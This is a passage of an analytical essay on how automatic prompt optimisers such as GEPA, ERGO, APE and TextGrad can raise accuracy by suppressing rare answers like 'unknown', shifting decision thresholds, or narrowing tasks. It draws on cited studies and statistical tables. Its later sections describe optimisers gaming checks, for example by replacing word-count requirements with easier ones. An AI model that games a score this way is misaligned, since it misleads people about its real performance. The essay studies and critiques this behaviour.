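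Better reasoning can also produce large gains on this task. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained a small model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested it on Web of Lies, among other tasks. Their starting prompt scored about 52%. An intermediate prompt, with instructions to write the relations between people as equalities and inequalities and work outwards from known cases, scored 67%. Both prompts list "unknown" as a valid answer, so the 15-point gain can't have come from removing that option.

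The starting prompt even gives a correct condition for answering "unknown", which applies, for example, when two people must have the same status but neither is linked to anyone whose honesty is known. This kind of instruction can separate a justified "unknown" from a premature one. GEPA reached 67.5% on the same task with a prompt that included an explicit proof-by-contradiction stage, which Sayana and colleagues consider better suited in theory to undecidable cases.

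These results make it credible that better reasoning partly explains the effect of the traced prompt, which also tells the model to start from known cases and follow their implications. They don't show how much it contributed. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about half of the puzzles before any optimisation, so it may have been less likely to give up than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sayana and colleagues also had fewer than 50 evaluation puzzles, with margins of error of seven to nine points either way on this task.

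The false claim and the high score are both well documented. The claim probably helped by making the task model commit more often, given how the softer prompts failed, but how much it helped is unknown. Melcer and colleagues chose this prompt because it had done particularly well, so some of its lead may have been luck. Repeating each ablation five times shows how much the task model's answers vary from run to run, but not how the prompt would do on different puzzles.

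They also warn that their results varied widely even with one model and one implementation of the optimiser, and that future models may behave differently.

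## How feedback and selection produce such rules

The rule against "unknown" in the logic-puzzle prompt began with a critic's false explanation, but an optimiser can produce a similar rule from accurate feedback. If the optimiser model happens to be shown only cases where the rare answer was wrong, banning that answer seems reasonable. Selection by accuracy then keeps the ban whenever it raises the score.

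### What a small batch leaves out

If "unknown" is the correct answer to 10% of questions, a random batch of three has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of containing no such question. The table gives this probability for other batch sizes and percentages, along with the batch size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one such question.

| Prevalence | None in a batch of 3 | None in 20 | None in 50 | Batch size for a 95% chance of at least one |
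|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 12% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 36% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 82% | 61% | 299 |

Running more batches doesn't solve the problem, because the optimiser model usually reads one batch at a time. The main runs of Melcer and colleagues went through 30 training questions in ten batches of three. If three of those questions had been "unknown" questions, at least seven of the ten batches would have contained none. The problem is a little smaller in Web of Lies, because each puzzle asks about three people. If one answer in ten were "unknown", independently of the others, a batch of three puzzles would lack one only 39% of the time.

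A batch without minority examples suggests banning "unknown" only if the task model also gave that answer by mistake. In the worked example, "unknown" was correct for 10% of questions and the model wrongly gave it on 30% of the rest. About 48% of three-question batches would contain at least one wrong "unknown" and no question where that answer was correct. An optimiser that draws ten batches will almost certainly get at least one of this kind.

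The rule "Never answer 'unknown'" is consistent with every example in a batch like that. A cautious reader would hesitate to draw a universal rule from three questions, especially when the list of allowed answers includes the answer it bans. But the optimiser model is meant to improve the prompt, and a firm general instruction looks like an improvement.

Reading more data at once avoids part of this problem. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rounds of small batches with a coding agent that writes programs to compute statistics over a whole collection of recorded runs. The agent could count how often "unknown" was correct, but it could still ban the answer after finding that it was usually wrong, and the method has no validation step to test the resulting prompt.

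### Feedback from errors alone

Some optimisers restrict the feedback further by showing the optimiser model only the task model's errors, as ProTeGi does when it generates criticism. *TextResNet* (2026) gives its optimiser model a batch of failures and asks for a prompt "immune to the observed failure modes across ALL future inputs", which must also be "stricter than the original". These instructions are meant to produce general rules instead of patches for single examples, but a ban on a rare answer meets both requirements.

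Before the ban, the model in the worked example gets 706 of its 2,000 questions wrong. It wrongly answers "unknown" on 540 of them, confuses "yes" and "no" on 126, and gives a definite answer on 40 where "unknown" was correct. An optimiser model given only these errors gets more than 13 times as many examples of needless "unknown" answers as of missed ones, and none of the 160 questions that the model correctly answered "unknown".

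The distortion would exist even if the task model used "unknown" well. A list of errors includes only the wrong uses of "unknown", whether the model's precision for that answer is 23% or 99%. Precision determines whether banning the answer raises accuracy, and it can't be calculated from the errors alone.

Hard tasks can have the same effect by accident. The optimiser used by Melcer and colleagues shows the whole batch, including the right answers. But if the task model solves only 20% of the puzzles, about half of all three-puzzle batches contain only errors. The batch that led to the traced rule contained only errors.

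*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) found that optimiser models struggled to understand why task models failed and to write a suitable prompt in a single revision. It also found that task models often didn't follow the new instructions properly. Models have improved a great deal since then, but both problems recurred in the logic-puzzle runs. These problems favour blunt rules, because an optimiser can ban giving up without knowing why the task model gave up, and a ban is easier to obey than advice about when giving up is justified.

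### ERGO: showing successes as well

ERGO (Error-Guided Optimization), which Cui and colleagues propose for text classification, shuffles about 200 training examples and splits them into batches of 20, using each example exactly once. After each batch, the optimiser model receives all the correct answers as well as all the errors. It must identify which classes the task model confuses, write rules to separate them and rewrite the whole prompt. The next round uses the new prompt even if it is worse than the last, and ERGO returns the version with the best validation accuracy.

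Cui and colleagues include the correct answers because, without them, the optimiser model "over-generalizes a rule and damages cases the prompt already handles". This is plausible, but they ran no ablation without the correct answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown. For a rare answer, the larger batch probably matters as much. In the worked example, a batch of 20 has an 81% chance of containing at least one correctly used "unknown", compared with 22% for a batch of three.

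Generalising from a single error can produce a good rule. In TREC, a dataset of questions to be sorted into six types, questions about companies and other organisations are, oddly, labelled "human beings". In one run, the task model classified a question about a Japanese electronics company under "entities". ERGO turned this error into the rule that questions about organisations belong under "human beings", which corrected more than 25 test answers across the runs. A ban on "unknown" can arise in the same way. The TREC rule works because it holds across the whole dataset, which a single batch can't establish.

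Cui and colleagues give the recall for each TREC class. They compare ERGO with a prompt that simply contains 20 varied worked examples.

| Correct class | 20 worked examples | ERGO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human beings | 89.9% | 95.4% | +5.5 |
| Description | 89.2% | 92.8% | +3.6 |
| Entities | 81.2% | 82.2% | +1.0 |
| Numeric values | 99.8% | 98.8% | −1.0 |
| Locations | 85.5% | 82.2% | −3.4 |
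| Abbreviation | 91.1% | 86.7% | −4.4 |

The largest gain is in the class the rule was written for, and three other classes decline. The drop for "abbreviation", a rare class, may be chance. The percentages fit 41 and 39 correct answers out of 45, which would be nine questions in each of five runs, and a difference of two answers is too small to tell damage from chance. Average recall across the six classes was slightly higher with ERGO, at 89.7% against 89.4%. Over all eight datasets it was slightly lower, at 85.5% against 85.8%, with equal accuracy. These results don't suggest that ERGO sacrificed any class.

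Cui and colleagues compared balanced batches, which contain equal numbers of examples from every class, with ordinary shuffled batches in three runs on each of eight datasets. Shuffled batches gave accuracy 0.53 points higher overall, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.42) and results varied widely between datasets. Balanced batches gained 2.14 points on TREC and 1.78 on a task with 150 classes, but lost 5.00 on a set of questions from Yahoo Answers.

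Balanced batches misrepresent the base rates to the optimiser model. In the lease task, a third of the examples would be leases that don't give the answer, which might lead the optimiser model to treat "unknown" as a common answer. The comparison also measured only accuracy, so if balanced batches improved recall on a rare class at the expense of a common one, that would have counted as a loss.

Batches of 50 beat batches of 5 by 1.29 points (p = 0.0075). This fits the arithmetic above, though larger batches could help for many reasons unrelated to rare answers.

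### Training on wrong answers

If optimisers learned mainly from the content of each question, false answer keys should make their prompts much worse. Melcer and colleagues tested this on Web of Lies, GPQA (expert-level science questions) and Multistep Arithmetic, which uses made-up operations. They replaced the correct answer in the feedback with the next option in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies and a number up to 10 away from the correct one in the arithmetic. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout.

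They did this with both the usual chain of written feedback and a simpler method that produces a new prompt in one step. Each combination had 30 runs with naive selection and five with validated selection. The wrong answers did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons. The smallest p-value was about 0.20, against a threshold of 0.0125.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. For a large effect, it was 0.79 in each naive comparison but only 0.12 in each validated one. The naive runs are therefore fair evidence against a large drop, while the validated runs would usually have missed one.

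Removing the answers altogether did harm only on Web of Lies, where accuracy with naive selection fell significantly under both methods (p = 0.0022 for the one-step method and below 0.0001 for the feedback chain). Melcer and colleagues conclude that optimisers mostly learn the format of a task and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, keeping answers short enough for the length limit, and avoiding "unknown", and that they seldom learn much from any particular question.

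That would explain why a wrong answer key can be better than none. Suppose each random Web of Lies answer was drawn evenly from "yes", "no" and "unknown" for each of the three people. A task model that wrote "unknown" for all three would be marked wrong on 26 puzzles out of 27, on average. The feedback would be meaningless about each person, but it would still discourage answering "unknown" for all three. With no answer key, the optimiser model might accept those answers as correct.

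Two further results support this reading. Asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples raised accuracy on GPQA and the arithmetic but not on Web of Lies, so the useful habit on Web of Lies seems to have come from seeing answers marked wrong. When Melcer and colleagues ran the optimiser through the training questions ten times, it neither overfitted to them nor learned the false answers. A program that memorised its feedback should have done both, though they ran only five trials per dataset.

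A suppression rule is a habit of this general kind, which makes it easy for an optimiser to learn. Accurate answers still affect the wording, since direct evaluation typically led to the softer instructions on Web of Lies. Accurate answers may matter more at the selection stage. In an exploratory test with false training answers, also making the validation answers false lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic (p = 0.0238, against a threshold of 0.025). This is weak evidence at most, because each condition had only five runs.

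### What an average score can reward

Prompt optimisers are usually designed to maximise the average score per example, and *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), an audit of these optimisers, still defines the goal that way. When each answer is scored as right or wrong, that average is accuracy.

Macro-F1 doesn't fit this scheme because the value of fixing one mistake depends on all the others, so no fixed score for a single lease can reproduce it. F1 for one class equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct uses of the answer, FP the number of wrong uses and FN the number of times the model missed it. With the seed prompt, the lease model used "unknown" correctly 4 times, used it wrongly 12 times and missed it once, for an F1 of 38%. Removing one wrong use would add 2 points. If there had been only two wrong uses, removing one would have added 7 points.

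Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, encountered this limit when they compared their own optimiser with MIPROv2 and GEPA. They write that neither of those two can "natively optimize" macro-F1 or balanced accuracy, because both are built around a score for each example, although weighting the classes can turn balanced accuracy into such a score. They gave both optimisers a right-or-wrong score instead, while their own method chose its rules by macro-F1. The table shows balanced accuracy on the test sets.

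| Prompt | Contracts (rarest class 11%) | Conference reviews (37%) | Hospital readmission (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised, with step-by-step reasoning | 75.7% | 78.6% | 52.8% |
| MIPROv2 | 76.7% | 80.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 78.6% | 78.3% | 49.9% |
| Their own method | 78.9% | 81.5% | 59.3% |

The readmission task is to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient will return to hospital. GEPA's prompt did worse than the unoptimised one and no better than giving every patient the same answer. Its macro-F1 was 45.0%, close to the roughly 44% that a model would score if it never predicted readmission. Such a model would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

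These two figures don't prove that GEPA suppressed the rare answer. A model that predicted readmission at random for slightly more than half the patients would produce almost the same pair. But that model would be right only about 49% of the time, while one that never predicted readmission would be right 78% of the time, so a search for accuracy is much more likely to end up near the second. The recall for each class would confirm the suppression.

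The class mix in the training and validation data suggests that selection contributed more to these rules than feedback did. Zhou and colleagues gave all the optimisers 180 training examples with equal numbers from each class, so GEPA's optimiser model had plenty of readmissions to learn from. The 400 validation examples kept the natural proportions, where readmissions were rarer, so a prompt that seldom predicted readmission would do well on them.

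The other results show that optimising for accuracy doesn't always produce rules that suppress rare answers. MIPROv2 used the same data and scoring metric as GEPA, and it improved balanced accuracy on readmission by four points. GEPA improved balanced accuracy on the contracts, where the rarest class is even rarer. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the gap between the two optimisers may be luck. The advantage of selecting by macro-F1 is also hard to isolate, because the method of Zhou and colleagues builds its rules differently from the others.

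They saw a similar bias against the rare answer when they trained a small model's weights on the readmission task with a reward for correct answers. Without class balancing, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, although 22% were readmitted. The problem evidently doesn't depend on rewriting a prompt.

### Does GEPA's pool protect rare answers?

GEPA keeps a varied pool of prompts, which might seem to protect those that handle rare cases well. As Agrawal and colleagues describe it, GEPA records the highest score so far on each validation question and which prompts achieved it. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every question. It then picks a prompt to rewrite at random, with a probability proportional to the number of questions on which that prompt has or shares the top score.

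The 100 leases can stand in for a validation set. The cautious seed prompt and the prompt with the suppression rule both answer 83 leases correctly. Only the prompt with the rule gets another 12 right, and only the seed prompt gets 4 of the silent leases right. Both fail on the last lease and tie at zero. The seed prompt therefore leads or ties on 88 leases and the prompt with the rule on 96, so GEPA would choose the seed prompt as the parent about 48% of the time.

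That is real protection during the search, because a descendant of the seed prompt might fix the 12 needless "unknown"s and keep the 4 correct ones. It would get 99 leases right, compared with 95 for the ban. But if the optimiser model never produces such a prompt, GEPA returns the one with the highest average, which is the ban.

The protection also requires minority examples in the validation set. At 1% prevalence, a set of 50 questions contains none 61% of the time, and a prompt then gets no credit for handling them correctly. GEPA's entry test is weaker still, because a rewritten prompt joins the pool only after raising the average score on the same small batch that supplied the feedback. If no question in that batch has "unknown" as its correct answer, a rule banning that answer loses no points there.

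Agrawal and colleagues found that this way of choosing parents raised scores by an average of 12.4 points across four tasks, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the current best prompt. These overall scores don't show how rare answers fared. Protecting rare answers requires a separate check on each group of cases. In *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026), a version of GEPA used on a customer-service agent for merchants rejected any prompt whose average score on any of the agent's skills fell more than 0.02 below the original prompt's.

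### More rewrites, more chances

Validated selection could raise accuracy by stopping a bad rewrite from replacing a good prompt, which Melcer and colleagues call regression avoidance, or by trying several rewrites and picking out an unusually good one, which they call prompt discovery. To separate the two effects, they went back to Web of Lies with critic-based feedback, where validation had helped most. They made 40 new runs with naive selection and 15 runs each with one, two, three, four and five rewrites per batch.

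With one rewrite per batch, validation can only accept or reject it, so any benefit should come mainly from avoiding regressions. Runs with one rewrite per batch weren't significantly better than the naive runs (p = 0.44), but runs with five were (p = 0.0014). Accuracy also tended to rise with the number of rewrites, though fairly weakly (Kendall's τ = 0.246 on a scale from −1 to 1, p = 0.0025). In this setting, validation therefore seems to have helped mostly by choosing from a wider range of prompts.

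More rewrites also give a suppression rule more chances to appear. Suppose one rewrite in ten contains such a rule. An optimiser that writes one prompt for each of ten batches has a 65% chance of producing at least one, and an optimiser that writes five per batch has a chance above 99%. If the rule raises accuracy, it will tend to survive validation. Melcer and colleagues don't say how many of the high-scoring runs in this experiment relied on such a rule, so the gain from extra rewrites may have come partly or mostly from real improvements.

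They also warn against dismissing regression avoidance. Their long runs with naive selection gave the optimiser 100 batches in which to find a better prompt, yet performance stayed limited, perhaps because later rewrites undid earlier gains.

### Why validation misses the exploit

Validation is good at catching rules that fit only the training questions. If all three of one landlord's leases in a batch allowed pets, an optimiser might add the line "Leases from this landlord allow pets." New leases from the same landlord would soon show that the rule is wrong. Validation is unlikely to catch a ban on "unknown", because "unknown" is just as rare in the validation set and the task model overuses it there too.

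A larger validation set makes this worse because the original prompt is less likely to win by chance. In the worked example, the ban raises true accuracy by 5.5 points. It would beat the original prompt about three times in four on a random validation set of 50 questions, and about 99 times in 100 on a set of 400.

On a small validation set, a ban can also win by chance, even when it doesn't raise accuracy. If "unknown" were correct for 20% of questions and the model behaved as before, the ban would lower accuracy by four points. It would still win about one time in four on 50 validation questions, but only about 6% of the time on 400. Trying several rewrites increases the risk, because the optimiser selects for lucky scores as well as good prompts.

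Cui and colleagues found noise of this kind in MIPROv2, which compared prompts on batches of 35 examples. Scores on those batches exceeded test accuracy by up to 14 points. At a true accuracy of 85%, a score from 35 examples has a standard error of about six points, so an optimiser that keeps the highest of many such scores will often keep one that is high by chance. In 35% of runs, MIPROv2 found nothing better than the default instruction.

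Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, report even less reliable gains. They ran six optimisation methods three times each on four tasks, with Claude Haiku as the model. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the model with no optimisation, and the failure rate was higher with Amazon's Nova Lite. On one task, however, all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points.

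Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimisation helps only when a task rewards a form of output that the model can produce but doesn't by default. A task seems to meet this condition when the task model could give a definite answer but often outputs "unknown". If so, banning "unknown" may be one of the few changes that reliably raise the score on such a task.

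## Evidence from other optimisers and tasks

A direct test of prevalence hacking would run an optimiser for plain accuracy on questions with a rare answer, report the model's recall for every answer before and after, and check the winning prompts for a rule against the rare answer. Ideally, it would then repeat the run with that answer made common, to see whether the rule disappears. None of the studies discussed here does all of this. The hospital-readmission comparison by Zhou, Chen and colleagues comes closest, but it doesn't report recall for each class. Other studies provide parts of the evidence, some of which are weaker than they first appear.

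### Prompts that repeat the commonest answer

Prompt searches favoured common answers well before optimisers wrote readable instructions. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) studied prompts that make BERT, an early language model, fill a blank with a fact, as in "Dante was born in ___". The test had up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth. BERT got 31.1% right with hand-written prompts and 42.2% with AutoPrompt, which searches for strings of words that make the correct answers more likely. It got 48.6% with OptiPrompt, the paper's own method, which adjusts numerical vectors instead of words.

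Both methods learned from about 1,000 training facts per relation, none of which appeared in the test. These facts could still help with the test, because some answers are much more common than others. A program that always gave the most common answer in the training facts, without using a language model, scored 17.3%. Higher scores from the better prompts therefore don't necessarily show that they drew out more of the facts stored in BERT.

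To test whether prompts could exploit this, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers and ran the searches again. A random network contains no facts, so any correct answer must come from the training examples through the prompt. OptiPrompt still got about 20% right on a slightly reduced test set, compared with 51% for the real BERT, and virtually all of those correct answers were the most common one for their relation. AutoPrompt got none right, presumably because a search over words is harder to run on a random network. In a milder control, randomising only the vectors that represent input words, both methods found some prompts that worked.

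These controls show that a prompt can encode the most common answer, but not that prompts for the real BERT do so. To test this, the researchers counted how often each prompt made BERT give that answer. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts did so more than 95% of the time. One of them, a person's name followed by "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", makes BERT answer "bishop" for everyone in the test, although only 27% of them were bishops. Even changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

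In the breakdown by relation, the hand-written prompt got 0.5% of players' team positions right and AutoPrompt's got 41.7%. AutoPrompt's prompt was right for every midfielder and wrong for every other player. This lost almost no correct answers, because the hand-written prompt had hardly ever been right about the other players.

OptiPrompt's result on predicting the official languages of places is closer to prevalence hacking. Overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 58.6%. For 197 of the places tested, a classifier could guess the language from the training facts alone, and most of these had the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 87.3% on these places but fell from 57.3% to 51.2% on the other 769. The new prompt therefore got about 86 more of the predictable answers right and about 47 fewer of the less predictable ones.

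This wasn't the general pattern, because across all relations OptiPrompt also raised accuracy on the facts that the classifiers couldn't guess, from 24.3% to 33.0%. BERT doesn't follow instructions, and neither method wrote any, so the study is evidence about what a search will exploit, not about written rules.

### Moving the threshold

The clearest recent evidence comes from optimisers that write instructions. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) tested six of them, including APE, ProTeGi and GEPA, on CivilComments, a collection of online comments to label as toxic or non-toxic. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, labelled the comments, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the prompts.

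The original prompt ended with the rule "When unsure, prefer 0 (non-toxic) unless clear abusive intent". Eleven other versions, written for comparison with the 25 optimised prompts, changed only this line. Eight told the model to answer "toxic" only above a stated probability, from 20% to 90%. The other three described a lenient or strict attitude in words.

Such a line moves the decision threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the model gives a particular answer. A stricter moderator catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones, without being any better at telling them apart. A suppression rule sets the threshold so high that the model never gives the answer.

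To detect shifts in the threshold, Marchenko and Somov measured the lower of the two recalls, which they call worst-class accuracy. It changed significantly for 31 of the 36 prompts, rising for 14 and falling for 17. Balanced accuracy rose significantly for none and fell significantly for five. The largest gain in balanced accuracy was 0.7 percentage points, slightly less than expected by chance for the best of 36 prompts. The prompts clearly changed the model's behaviour, but they traded one kind of error for the other.

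Among comments that mention black people, one APE prompt raised the share of non-toxic comments that the model labelled correctly from 53% to about 75%, but lowered recall on toxic ones from 82.4% to 60.8%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common toxic comments are. The table applies the recalls from before and after the change to different mixes of toxic and non-toxic comments, assuming that the recalls stay the same.

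| Share of toxic comments | Accuracy, original prompt | Accuracy, APE prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.9% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 67.7% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 79.5% | 62.2% |

If 10% of the examples are toxic, an optimiser that selects by accuracy would gain almost 18 points from a prompt that is no better at recognising toxicity. A prompt that banned the answer "toxic" would score even higher, with 90% accuracy.

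The experiment itself produced no such ban. The test set had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, and most runs chose their final prompt by a form of balanced accuracy, so a ban would have lowered the score. The study shows that optimised prompts readily move a threshold, but it doesn't show what would happen if one answer were rare and the score were plain accuracy.

People who write prompts by hand face the same trade-off. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels et al. (2026) needed a prompt that makes a Gemini model flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared a prompt supplied by colleagues with eight of their own. Some of the eight included instructions to correct mistakes made by existing classifiers, while others were much simpler. None of them beat the colleagues' prompt on both false positives and false negatives.

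The trade-off was also roughly linear, so a given reduction in false positives added about the same number of missed attacks anywhere on the line. On a straight line, any score that adds up errors is lowest at one end, unless the weights exactly match the slope. If attacks are rare in the test data and every error counts the same, the most permissive prompt is likely to score best. Nine prompts on one task are thin evidence for a straight line, but they suggest that the trade-off comes from prompting itself and not from automated search.

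### Real gains and lucky ones

Prompt optimisation does more than move thresholds. Marchenko and Somov repeated their study on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and on toxic comments in six languages. They divided each test into groups by genre, language or the identity a comment mentions, and also measured the gain in the lowest balanced accuracy of any group.

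| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with the original | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Lower recall: significant rises / falls | 14 / 17 | 19 / 9 | 0 / 10 |
| Balanced accuracy: significant rises / falls | 0 / 5 | 15 / 7 | 0 / 2 |
| Best gain in the worst group (points) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Gain expected from luck (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The last row is the chance baseline. If 36 prompts are exactly as good as the original, a few will still score higher on any given test set, and the best of them will look like an improvement. This false gain grows with the number of prompts compared.

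Marchenko and Somov use resampling to estimate how much the best of N equally good prompts would gain by luck. They draw 4,000 new test sets from the examples in the real one and calculate every prompt's gain over the original prompt on each. They then subtract that prompt's gain on the real test set, which leaves only the variation due to the choice of examples. The baseline is the average, across all resamples, of the largest remaining value in each. Every prompt is scored on the same resamples, so the method allows for similar prompts being lucky together.

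The results evidently depend heavily on the task. Chance produced a gain at least as large as the observed one in 74% of resamples on CivilComments, but in only 1.4% on MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, 15 prompts also raised balanced accuracy on the whole test, which simply trading one kind of error for the other can't explain. Measured by the average score of the weakest groups, APE beat the original prompt in all nine of its MultiNLI runs but in none of its nine CivilComments runs.

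In the six-language test, one GEPA prompt raised recall on toxic Amharic comments from 59.9% to 85.0%, while the share of harmless ones labelled correctly fell from 84.3% to 71.4%. A lower threshold for calling a comment toxic could explain most of this change. But the best of the one-line edits caught only 76% of toxic Amharic comments at almost the same rate of false alarms, so the GEPA prompt also helped the model distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. In German, the same prompt raised the threshold, and recall on toxic comments fell from 79.5% to 68.7%. German then became the weakest language, which is why the gain in the worst group looks smaller than the 6.1-point gain in balanced accuracy for Amharic.

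Optimisation can therefore make a model give a neglected answer more often instead of suppressing it, at least when selection rewards balanced accuracy in the weakest group.

### Gains that didn't transfer

Four prompts significantly improved results for the group that had been weakest with the original prompt. Marchenko and Somov ran these four unchanged on two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the original prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma and did poorly on mostly the same groups. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in points, for the group each prompt had improved.

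| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, first run, Amharic | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| GEPA, second run, Amharic | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| APE, "verbatim" genre of MultiNLI | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| GEPA, "verbatim" genre of MultiNLI | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

On the other models, three of the four MultiNLI results were significant losses and the fourth showed no change. The gains were likely to shrink somewhat, because these prompts had stood out on Gemma partly by luck, but luck would not usually turn a gain into a significant loss. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the optimisers had fitted these prompts to Gemma's particular errors.

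Which way a prompt moves the threshold also depends on the model. The effects of the 25 CivilComments prompts on the lower recall correlated at only 0.28 between Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, although each model's results were very consistent across two measurements.

A suppression rule should be at least as sensitive to a change of model, because models differ in how often their "unknown" answers are wrong. A firm that replaces its model but keeps the old prompt could lose correct "unknown" answers for little gain.

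### Seven checks on a reported gain

Marchenko and Somov derive seven checks from their results. They designed the checks for groups of examples, but most apply equally well to rare answers.

| Check | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Scores without groups | Did the lower recall and balanced accuracy change on the whole test? |
| Random groups | Do randomly formed groups give the same result as the real ones? |
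| Chance baseline | Is the best gain larger than luck would give the best of N prompts? |
| Stability | Does the weakest group stay the weakest when the examples are resampled? |
| Number of groups | Does the result survive a coarser or finer division? |
| Original weakest group | Did the group that started out worst improve? |
| Another model | Does the gain appear on a second task model? |

The first six need only the answers already collected, while the seventh needs new answers, which cost less than $2.50 per benchmark for the relevant prompts.

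The first check matters most for a rare answer, because an ordinary threshold shift or a complete ban changes the recalls in opposite directions, which does not show up in plain accuracy. The chance baseline matters too, because recall on a rare answer is measured on few examples. If "unknown" is correct for 20 of 400 test questions, a measured recall of 80% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

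Splitting a test into small parts can also hide real effects. When Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI examples into ten random groups, the number of significant gains among the 22 optimised prompts fell from 17 to zero, although the answers were the same. They also recorded 18 predictions before collecting the data for their follow-up studies. Five held, four held in part and nine failed, which they give as one reason to rely on checks instead of expectations.

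### A low macro-F1 with another likely cause

*A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods from the DSPy library for optimising a prompt for accuracy. The prompt asked GPT-4o to judge whether an answer was faithful to a document. MIPROv2 had the highest accuracy, at 85.9%, against 80.9% for the original prompt. But its macro-F1 was only 41%, against 80% for the original, which at first looks like a strong case of suppression.

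A model that had stopped using one of its two answers could produce a macro-F1 that low, but not the other figures Sarmah and colleagues report. MIPROv2 scored 82% on weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its number of examples. A model that always gave the same answer and was right 85.9% of the time would have scored about 79%.

Malformed answers are a more likely cause. If the scoring program treated two unexpected outputs as extra classes, each with an F1 of zero, the average over four classes would be half the average over the two real ones. Doubling 41% gives 82%, which matches the weighted figure. Two other methods had a macro-F1 of 23% and a weighted F1 of 80%, which would fit five extra classes. Sarmah and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and only the raw outputs could confirm it.

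They did notice a different imbalance, in which the optimised prompts scored higher overall but did worse on examples from some of the six sources. They suggest that the optimisers chose worked examples mainly from sources the model already handled well. This is plausible, but some of the differences are tiny. For example, MIPROv2's drop from 96.8% to 90.3% on questions about Covid research fits a change of two answers out of 31.

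### Passing a test by narrowing the task

Optimisers can also game a score when no answer is rare. *PrefPO* introduced an optimiser of the same name. One model call compares the outputs of two prompts and explains which is better, and another rewrites the losing prompt. The paper compares it with TextGrad on 148 writing tasks with requirements a program can check, such as a minimum word count. GPT-4o had failed each task at least once in 20 attempts. The optimisers rewrote each task's prompt separately, using GPT-5 for feedback and revision.

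Some rewritten prompts replaced the requirement with a narrower one that was easier to pass. TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the task allowed. For a poem that had to end with a set question, TextGrad's prompt grew to 4,002 characters and banned apostrophes, quotation marks and accented letters throughout the poem. PrefPO reached the same perfect pass rate with a 350-character prompt.

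The paper calls this prompt hacking. It resembles a suppression rule because the prompt gives up legitimate outputs to make a pass more likely, and losing them doesn't lower the score. The mechanism is different because it doesn't depend on how often any answer is correct. Some of the narrowing is also harmless. Few users would object to a prompt that tells the model to aim for 240 words when the limit is 300.

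GPT-4.1 checked whether each prompt added unnecessary restrictions, with a majority vote over three runs. It flagged 12.8% of the original prompts.

| Optimiser | Flagged by the judge | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 91.5% |
| PrefPO with minimal edits | 31% | 75.7% | 88.7% |

The minimal-edit version adds an instruction to change the prompt as little as possible. It produced about nine fewer flagged prompts out of 148 than ordinary PrefPO and passed about ten fewer tasks. The uncertainty on both pass rates is around six or seven points, so the drop in passed tasks may be partly due to chance. The minimal-edit instruction can't explain the much larger gap between TextGrad and PrefPO. The paper suggests that comparing two outputs leads to more cautious edits, and that rewriting only the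 losing prompt makes bad changes less likely to build up, but it doesn't test either idea separately.

The flag rates are only a rough measure. The judge flagged one original prompt for including "Make sure the response is in English", which isn't gaming. Its three votes usually agreed, but a judge can be consistently wrong, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones. Length may also have inflated TextGrad's rate, because the judge had to check every line and fail a prompt for any unnecessary restriction. TextGrad's prompts were on average almost 15 times as long as the originals, while PrefPO's were about five times as long.

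This judge would probably miss a ban on "unknown", because its instructions are to count only restrictions on structure or format and ignore restrictions on content. Falsely stating in a prompt that every question has an answer is a restriction on content.

The same paper includes a task that could have been used to test for suppression. The model must decide whom a pronoun refers to, or answer that the sentence is ambiguous. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.8% without optimisation to 69.8% with GEPA, 77.6% with MIPROv2 and 81.8% with PrefPO. The paper doesn't report recall for "ambiguous", so the optimised prompts could have biased the model against that answer or towards it. A standard prompt with three worked examples scored 85.6%, higher than any of the optimisers, and one of those examples had "ambiguous" as its correct answer.

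## When the suppressed answer is "I don't know"

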